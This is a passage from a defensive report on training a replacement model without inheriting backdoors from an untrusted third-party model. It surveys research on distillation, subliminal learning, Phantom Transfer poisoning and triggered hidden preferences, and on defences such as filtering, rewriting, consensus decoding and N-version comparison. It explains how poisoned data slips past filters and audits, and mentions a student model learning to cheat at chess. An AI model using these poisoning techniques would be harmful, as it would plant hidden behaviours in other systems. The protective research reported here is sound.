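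In *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) tested a harder case with image classifiers. All seven teachers had backdoors, with different triggers that led to the same wrong answer. The researchers averaged the teachers' logits, used the averages and a small set of clean images to train an intermediate model, and distilled that model into a smaller student. The attack success rate fell to about 0.1% on handwritten digits and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. On the digits, a vote among the seven teachers had left it at 5.6%.

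These are good results, but they don't show that extra teachers would stop the attacks that survive distillation. Heydari and colleagues used simple triggers such as coloured squares and faint overlays, and similar triggers nearly vanished with only one teacher in Lee and colleagues' tests. Averaging also doesn't help much if the teachers share a flaw. Developers train on many of the same web pages and on one another's outputs, so two models that look independent might have learned from the same poisoned text.

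The method is also awkward for large language models. The teachers' probabilities can be averaged directly only if the models divide text into the same tokens, and models from different developers usually don't. Running each extra 32-billion-parameter teacher over a full pretraining corpus would also cost about \$520,000, so seven would cost \$3.6 million, more than Ai2's whole run. The company could avoid both problems with text distillation. It could have two or three models answer the same few thousand programming prompts, run the same security tests on all the answers, and keep only those that pass.

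### Text instead of probabilities

In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, the choice between logits and text mattered more than any other. With the common-word trigger and the same questions, switching from logits to text lowered the larger Gemma student's rate from 85.5% to 1.5%.

Using logits but giving them less weight is a weaker remedy. Lee and colleagues lowered the teacher's weight $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.5, so that the student learned more from the true labels. The success rate of one of their triggers fell from 94.8% to 52.5%, but the other's stayed at about 95%.

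Another advantage of text, for a company worried about insecure code, is that people can read and run it. They can't review the teacher's probabilities in the same way, because there are tens of thousands for every token. The company can search the answers for known weaknesses and discard any program that fails its tests. If it started with a pretrained student and asked the third-party model for 20,000 answers, people could check every one.

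Distilling through text instead of logits loses some capability. Logits carry more information per prompt, so the student would probably need more text to learn as much. In one of Mansurov and colleagues' tests, however, the two methods did equally well. They trained some teachers on the science questions of GPQA and distilled them on unrelated questions, and the students' average GPQA score rose by 4.8 points with either method.

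That result is also a warning, because the students had never seen the science questions. Ordinary answers on other subjects passed on some of what the teachers had learned, and so did sequences of numbers, which raised the average by 3.2 points. The gains are small, about ten questions on a test of 198, and one student gained two points from the number sequences of a teacher that had never trained on GPQA. On a second science test, though, the smallest Qwen student gained 7.3 points from the text of a teacher trained on that test's practice questions and lost 0.8 points with a clean teacher.

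Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how broadly the training changed the teacher. Learning a subject slightly changes its answers to almost all prompts, while a backdoor changes them mainly when the trigger is present. If they are right, text distillation protects the company better against a narrow backdoor than against a general habit, such as a slight preference for outdated encryption in all the code the third-party model writes.

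## Training on text that an untrusted model wrote

A company might let the third-party model write some of its training data, because text distillation kept out nearly every backdoor in tests by Mansurov and colleagues, and people can read and run what the model writes. But in the same tests, even number sequences passed on some of what a teacher model had learned about science, which nobody would have noticed by reading the numbers. Companies that never use the third-party model have this problem too. For example, other developers' models wrote nearly all the fine-tuning answers for Ai2's Olmo 3 reasoning model.

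### Preferences that pass through random numbers

Cloud and others described this effect in 2025, in a study that *Nature* published the following year, and called it subliminal learning. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, followed the same procedure:

1. Instruct a model to love owls, and use it as the teacher.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
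3. Discard any answer that mentions owls or breaks the format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls far more often than before, although it has trained only on numbers. Cloud and others also passed on animal preferences through code, and harmful tendencies through worked maths solutions. Egan and colleagues got the effect with lists of minerals, lists of names and news summaries, though its strength varied. A preference for whales passed through the summaries almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

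In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student model that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on them named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

Cloud and others likewise found that a preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting model matters. In a simplified version, the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher's training shifts its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step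 of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights shift by

$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{T}J\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, whatever the input is about, as long as the teacher's training changed its output on that input.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, both initially zero. Its output on number prompts is $w_1+w_2$, and its liking for owls is $w_2$. Training the teacher raises $w_2$ to 0.3, which also raises its output on number prompts to 0.3. A student that starts from the same zero weights is then trained to match that output. Because both weights affect the output equally, gradient descent raises each to 0.15. The student now matches the teacher on number prompts and has half its liking for owls. In a different model, the liking for owls might depend on a weight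 that number prompts don't use, and the same training would not affect it.

The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will pick up. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers a more specific account, in which the student learns a direction in its internal activations that pushes it towards the trait. The 2026 paper found that preferences the researchers couldn't produce by adding such a direction, including those for raccoons and frogs, didn't pass to the student through number sequences either. Each direction also fitted text from its own model better than text from another model.

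A shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences with different settings and compared them with controls trained on numbers from an unmodified model. Most of the students in the table were Pythia models with 160 million weights. The last column gives the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal.

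| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is another reason to prefer text to logits.

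They also tested students taken from various points in pretraining. Training on number sequences had little effect on early checkpoints, and transfer rose sharply in later ones, at a point that differed between models. If this holds for larger models, model-written text is less risky early in a pretraining run from random weights than in fine-tuning. But the early checkpoints trained briefly on one teacher's numbers, whereas a pretraining run might include billions of words from the same model.

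Testing the student for the trait the company suspects may not be enough. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, instructed teachers to prefer particular colours, animals or cities. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Each student started from the same model as its teacher.

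### Phantom Transfer

In 2026 Draganov and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary instruction data, which is closer than random numbers to what companies use for fine-tuning. They gave the 52,000 prompts of the Alpaca set to a teacher model, either Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and instructed it to love a chosen target and to answer briefly. They arbitrarily picked Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom as targets.

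They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target. Another language model, which had been told how the attack worked, read each remaining answer three times and discarded any that showed the slightest sign of favouring the target. The answers that were left looked like a harmless data set for teaching a model to be concise. One, for example, explained an API, the interface between two programs, as "A software intermediary."

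The researchers fine-tuned four student models on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of "Name your favourite…". Students of a teacher with no target almost never named the targets, but nearly all combinations of poisoned teacher, student and target produced a clear preference for the target. The main exception was Stalin with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, possibly because GPT-4.1's safety training kept it from adopting the persona.

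This text worked well across model families, unlike most number sequences. The table shows how often three other student models named the target after training on 20,000 answers from Gemma 3. After training on clean answers, all three named the target 0% of the time.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

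Oddly, the student model most closely related to the teacher was the hardest to influence on Reagan. Draganov and colleagues suspect that all these models learn similar associations in pretraining between a way of writing and the things it goes with. Their strictest filter caught only a few answers in the pro-British set, but these suggest how this might work. One listed "Bin liners", a British term, among the things people forget to buy for a party. A filter that examines one answer at a time misses fainter hints, but thousands of them together may still influence the student.

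They tested 11 defences on the data, including a control that deleted a random tenth of it. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on answers from Gemma 3, with the control and with three of the strongest defences.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a random tenth (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| A language model that knows the attack and the target removes suspect answers | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
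| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| A classifier trained on poisoned examples removes similar ones | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Rewriting cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets, a larger effect than the marginal one Draganov and colleagues report for their strongest defences, though it did less for the larger GPT-4.1. Still, insecure code on a quarter of requests would be unacceptable in a payment system, and no defence stopped the attack on all four targets. Filters based on word counts and language models' judgement flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as in clean data.

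The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. Two thousand poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with explicit triggers, where adding clean data did little to prevent them. With 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for prompts that left less room for choice.

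Audits of the finished models caught only some of the attacks. Petri, an automated tool that uses one language model to question another, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A language model that read the answers flagged every test of the pro-Reagan student models as suspicious, but it also flagged 30% of tests of a clean model.

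The researchers also hid a preference behind a trigger. They had a pro-Reagan teacher rewrite half the prompts and a pro-Catholic teacher answer them, and left the other half clean. The students favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and direct questions revealed the preference much less often. Reversing the teachers' roles worked much worse.

These results concern opinions, and the researchers didn't test coding quality. The teacher also followed an instruction to favour its target in every answer. The developer of the third-party model could likewise train it to favour, say, a particular software library, and every answer the company received would then have that slant. A backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary prompts needn't slant the answers to them.

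### A backdoor that passed through numbers

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that an inactive backdoor can pass from one model to another through unrelated text. They trained a Qwen model with nine billion weights to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and had it write number sequences. They then trained a student, another copy of the original Qwen model, on these sequences, which contained no names or French.

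Trained on 90,000 sequences and the teacher's probabilities, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had trained on. It never did so on prompts with men's names or no name. It also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teacher hadn't seen in training. The teacher's rate was 95.5%, and the three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

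The student needed far more data when it trained on sampled text alone. It gave no answers in French until it had trained on about 3.4 million sequences. The share of its answers in French rose to 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the last checkpoint.

This doesn't contradict the results of Mansurov and colleagues, because the two experiments differed in several ways:

- The amount of data. Mansurov and colleagues showed each student 3,000 answers three times, or 9,000 examples. Dubiński and colleagues needed nearly 400 times as many before the first French answer.
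- The teacher. For the run on sampled text, they made the teacher by adding a fixed vector to its internal numbers. That changes its calculations on every prompt, including number prompts, and may leave more traces than fine-tuning on a particular phrase.
- The trigger. Women's names are a broad category that the model already recognises, while Mansurov and colleagues used specific words and numbers.
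- The method of training. Mansurov and colleagues adjusted all the weights. Dubiński and colleagues trained small added matrices and found that the result depended strongly on where they put them.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The amount of data probably matters most, because sampling noise can hide a faint signal. A company that collects 20,000 answers is much closer to the experiment in which nothing passed, while one that copies Olmo 3's fine-tuning, with about 2.25 million examples far longer than a row of numbers, is closer to the other experiment.

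Ordinary abilities passed from teacher to student more easily. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca prompts, and removed anything about spelling from the answers. A student built on the same model improved its letter counting from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on these answers. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored about the same as its control (9.5% against 9.3%). In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, those students learned from the teacher's probabilities, not just from the text it wrote.

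### Looking for the signal itself

If reading the text doesn't help, the company could measure what each piece of text does to the student. Data attribution estimates how much a training example $z$ contributed to an unwanted answer $q$. One version uses the formula

$$\text{influence}(z)=\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)^{T}H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(q).$$

The two gradients give the weight changes that would make $z$ and $q$ more likely, and the matrix $H$ corrects for how sensitive the model is to each change. If the two changes point the same way, training on $z$ also makes $q$ more likely, and the company can drop $z$.

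*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on number sequences, using three models and three animals per model. The best method worked well for a preference for dogs in a Qwen model. The 30% of examples it ranked highest produced the full effect, and students trained only on the lowest-ranked examples named dogs less often than the original model. The separation was much weaker for elephants in the same model. In Olmo 3 7B, ranking whole examples barely worked except for dogs.

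Masking single tokens so that the student didn't learn from them was more reliable than dropping whole examples. Masking divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, usually worked best. Finding these tokens requires several teachers that differ only in their preferences, but the company has only one third-party model. All three attribution methods also need the unwanted answer $q$, and a company that knew the hidden behaviour could test for it directly.

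Egan and colleagues designed their method, STIFLE, for someone who doesn't know the trait. It relies on the idea that a teacher's hidden trait affects everything it writes, while different tasks call on different skills. The user has the teacher write data for several unrelated tasks and fine-tunes the same starting model separately on each. This gives one set of weight changes per task. With $\bar\Delta$ for their average and $S$ for the matrix of how they vary between tasks, the estimated trait is the direction

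$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

Suppose three tasks change the weights by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 along the trait, and by 2, 8 and 5 along some useful skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the trait is hard to see in the average. But dividing each average by its variance, which is 0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill, gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill.

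In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, Egan and colleagues calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on a tenth task. The animal preference disappeared and the student still did its task. When they pushed the weights much further along the direction, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let an investigator identify the trait.

The method produces a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one model, with teacher and student starting from the same weights. They leave backdoors to future work. The method assumes that the trait appears in every task, and a backdoor that hardly affects ordinary answers would violate that assumption.

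*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "weight lens" that needs only one trained student. The lens identified the trait of nearly every student tested, but again the traits were simple preferences such as favourite animals.

### Rules for using model-written text

No filter tested so far can make text from an untrusted model safe, so the company should choose training data by its source. For its payment system, it should leave out everything the suspect developer's models wrote, at least in fine-tuning. This applies to public data sets too, and the company should also treat answers as suspect if nobody recorded which model wrote them.

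Excluding all model-written text is safer still but expensive. If a programmer needs an hour to write one example and costs \$60 an hour, 20,000 examples would cost \$1.2 million, nearly half as much as the GPUs for a model like Olmo 3. The company could instead write 2,000 examples itself for \$120,000 and use a model for the rest.

That model should come from a developer the company trusts, and should not share a starting model with the student. Different starting weights greatly weakened the signal in number sequences but protected much less against Phantom Transfer, so the choice of developer matters more. Using several unrelated models to write the answers is better than using one, because a slant in one model's answers would affect less of the data. This doesn't protect against explicit triggers, which the company has to search for separately.

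If the company does use the third-party model, it should collect text rather than probabilities, and thousands of answers rather than millions. It should ask for short programs with a precise specification, since open-ended answers carried the hidden preferences best. A trusted model can then rewrite the answers, which weakened Phantom Transfer in most cases. The company should run its security tests on the rewritten code.

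These rules are based on experiments with preferences, French answers and refusals. Nobody has tested whether a habit such as choosing outdated encryption can spread from one model family to another through code that passed security tests, or measured what happens when a 32-billion-parameter model trains from random weights on a corpus that one untrusted model partly rewrote. The effect of Phantom Transfer grew with student size in tests on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so results from small students may understate the risk.

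## Judging the retrained model

Even untampered runs of the same recipe normally produce different weights, so the company has to judge the retrained model by its behaviour. To do that, it needs to know how much behaviour usually differs between models from two untampered runs.

### How much honest runs differ

The most direct evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended the Pythia suite to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs shared code, data and settings. Only the seeds differed, which changed the starting weights and how the text was grouped into batches.

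Test scores hardly varied. Only two of the 50 runs scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of the four tasks that the models could do at all. Both were 410-million-weight models whose loss had jumped during training.

The individual answers varied much more. Agreement between runs settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

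Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With four options and evenly spread answers, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions. Two runs with equal scores can therefore give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

Small models often guess, so two 32-billion-parameter models would probably agree with each other more often than two small ones. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong.

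Safety behaviour also depends on the pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 pretraining runs of a one-billion-weight model, three on each of 25 data mixtures, and gave each the same safety training twice. They then measured how often each model complied with each of about 3,200 harmful requests. The compliance patterns had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data. Repeating a run with its original seed on other hardware made the patterns only slightly more similar. A company that copies Olmo 3's recipe therefore can't rely on Ai2's safety tests and has to run its own.

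*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends repeating a recipe before comparing it with another. Its repeated fine-tuning runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest. Short tests add further noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a single model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the random choices during testing changed, and they varied most on tests with 30 or 40 questions.

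For the payment system, the company should set its pass marks before it sees any results. It might set a minimum share of unseen programming tasks that the model must solve and a maximum share of its programs that may contain a known weakness. Repeating the post-training of a model that answers directly costs about \$14,000, so the company can afford to run it with five seeds and judge the replacement against the spread of their scores. It can't afford to repeat full-size pretraining this way. Ten runs of a two-billion-weight model would cost about \$69,000 at Puro-2B's price and give a rough idea of the spread, although the *PolyPythias* outliers appeared only at the largest size. A replacement that scores far below the expected range is more likely to have a bug in its data or training than a backdoor.

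### Agreement with the third-party model

If the company also runs the replacement alongside the third-party model, a close match on ordinary requests is weak evidence that the original was clean, because a backdoor needn't affect ordinary answers.

If a trigger appears in a share $p$ of ordinary queries, the chance that $n$ test queries include it is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx np.$$

If a trigger appears once in a billion queries, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires three billion tests. At the price of running a 32-billion-parameter model over a corpus, processing the input alone for that many 500-token requests would cost about \$140,000 per model. An attacker can also make the trigger far rarer than one in a billion by choosing a random string.

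Even if a test query contains the backdoor's trigger, someone still has to notice the result. Suppose two models without backdoors write noticeably different code for 20% of requests. Comparing the original and retrained models on a million queries would then produce about 200,000 disagreements, and a reviewer would have to find any triggered one among them.

Comparison is more useful when the company chooses the inputs. It can send both models the same request many times, adding possible triggers such as its own name, its file paths or a particular year, and look for changes that appear only in the code the third-party model writes. This tests only the triggers the company thinks to try.

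### Using two models together

The company could keep both models in service instead of comparing them once, using an answer only when they agree and investigating when they don't. Safety engineers call the general approach N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways ran two programs for signal control around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed. Comparing two versions also lets engineers run many tests without working out the right answers by hand.

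Two language models almost never write the same program word for word, so the company would have to compare what the programs do. An insecure payment program can return the same results as a secure one, so besides running both programs on the same inputs, the company has to compare their security choices, such as whether each checks certificates and which encryption it uses. A programmer reviews any difference. If the models disagree on 20% of 1,000 daily requests, programmers have 200 differences to review each day, so the company may have to limit the comparison to a short list of security choices.

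### How independent the two models are

All this assumes that the two models rarely go wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six programs never failed in a million random tests, and the worst failed in less than 1% of them. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight failed at once. Four programmers, for example, had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

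Critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, blamed the way the students in the experiment had developed the programs. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own. They also explained that programs can fail together even when their faults look unrelated. They never claimed that redundancy is useless, and in their experiment groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of tests, compared with an average of 0.07% for single programs.

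Testing can't establish how often a retrained model fails when failures are very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't measure failure rates as low as life-critical software needs, or justify assuming that separately programmed versions fail independently at those rates.

Trained models also share errors. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly at rate $e$, and both are wrong at the same time at rate $b$. They then disagree at rate $2(e-b)$. If they disagree as often as each is wrong, as the rule of thumb predicts, then $b=e/2$, so each model shares half of its errors with the other. If their errors were independent and $e=5\%$, each would share only one in twenty.

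Models from different companies aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their developers and architectures differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests shared web data as one cause.

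Comparing the retrained model with the original misses honest mistakes that both share. If both learned an outdated encryption method from the same tutorials, for example, they will agree on it. A backdoor escapes the comparison only if it is in both models and the same input triggers it in both. A malicious developer can't arrange this without access to the second model, but an outsider can by poisoning web pages that both models train on, and so can an untrusted model that wrote fine-tuning text for both. Training twice on one corpus with different seeds doesn't prevent this, because both models train on every poisoned page. For real protection, the company needs separate data sources, tools and staff for the two models.

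### Consensus sampling and decoding

Two recent proposals combine models inside the process that generates an answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which:

1. Pick a model at random and have it write a complete answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the $k$ models was to write that answer.
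3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these likelihoods, divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If it isn't accepted, start again. After $R$ failures, give no answer.

The other models assign a very low likelihood to a program that only a backdoored model would write, so the procedure almost always rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unacceptable answers, the procedure's chance of giving one is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models. Nobody has to define the set in advance.

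With two models and $s=1$, this bound requires only one clean model, but the other can make the system refuse to answer. Guaranteeing a limit on refusals requires a majority of clean models that also overlap, meaning that they give similar likelihoods to the same answers. If two of three models are clean and overlap by at least 0.2, the system refuses at most $0.9^R$ of the time, which is 35% for $R=10$ and 4% for $R=30$. Raising $R$ from 10 to 30 also triples the bound on risk.

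The main practical obstacle is too little overlap between the models. Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, so two honest models may almost never agree on a long program. The approach works better for short choices, such as picking an encryption method from a list. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the last step so that the system sometimes returns one of the rejected answers instead of none, but returning none is safer for payment code.

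*Defense via Consensus* (2026) compares models one token at a time, which avoids the problem with length. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues assume that a company has fine-tuning data for one task from several suppliers. The company fine-tunes a separate copy of one base model on each supplier's data, combines the copies' probabilities at every token to write new answers, and trains a fresh copy of the base model on those answers.

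Their simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any model gives each token, then rescales the results to add up to one. A quorum rule uses the $q$-th highest probability instead. The table applies both rules to the certificate setting from the distillation example, with invented numbers. The minimum rule combines one clean and one triggered model, while the quorum rule, with $q=2$, combines two clean models and one triggered model.

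| Next token | Clean model | Triggered model | Minimum rule | Quorum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| False | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The minimum rule picks the insecure setting more than half the time, because the triggered model gives the secure one almost no probability. The quorum rule gives the clean answer as long as two of the three models are clean. A third rule keeps only the changes from the base model that all the fine-tuned models share. It would also give the clean answer here, even if only one fine-tuned model is clean, as long as the base model is clean.

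In one test, this third rule kept 86% to 88% accuracy at classifying users' requests, against 66% for the base model. Only 2.5% to 5% of its medical answers were bad, even when three of the four models had trained on bad medical advice. A less strict quorum of three out of four gave 1 bad answer out of 80 with one badly trained model, 13 with two and 36 with three. But requiring all models to agree can remove a useful skill that one supplier's data didn't teach.

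Narang and colleagues don't prove that their method removes harmful behaviour. It assumes that more suppliers teach the useful skill than pass on any one harmful behaviour, so a single attacker posing as several suppliers would defeat it. They didn't test attackers who know the rule. All the models start from the same base, so a backdoor in that base could survive every rule. The company could use the method to protect its fine-tuning, but only if it has other reasons to trust the base model.

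### Records for a later reviewer

Someone may have to judge the replacement again years later, after a supplier admits to tampering or a researcher finds poisoned pages. That reviewer will need:

- Hashes of the data as collected, after filtering and in the form the model read. The seed alone isn't a practical substitute for the last. The code that trained Pythia shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so each seed produces different sequences, and van der Wal and colleagues published the shuffled files for each one.
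- The exact versions of the training code, filters, tokenizer and software libraries, with the type and arrangement of the GPUs.
- Every random seed, a hash of the starting weights, and a note of any other seeds that the team tried first.
- Logs of the loss and settings, and hashes of the checkpoints, lodged with someone outside the team during the run so that spot checks of training steps remain possible.
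- Every intervention, with its date, its reason and the person responsible. This covers restarts, changed settings, merged checkpoints and abandoned branches. Marin's cached copy of old test questions shows why the code alone isn't enough.
- The origin of every starting checkpoint, and of every model that wrote, rated or filtered training text.
- The pass marks, when the company set them, and all test results, including those of failed runs.

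A reviewer can partly check the claimed origin of a checkpoint. Chang and colleagues identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from with 98% accuracy, using its responses to a random 50 of their prompts. If a contractor had fine-tuned the third-party model and sold it as a fresh run, its pattern of refusals should resemble the original's far more than a new run's would. Chang's team varied only the order of the examples in post-training, though, so heavier fine-tuning might make the match less clear. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no publicly stated link between them. If the replacement and the third-party model matched that closely, the reviewer should ask for the logs of the first weeks of training.
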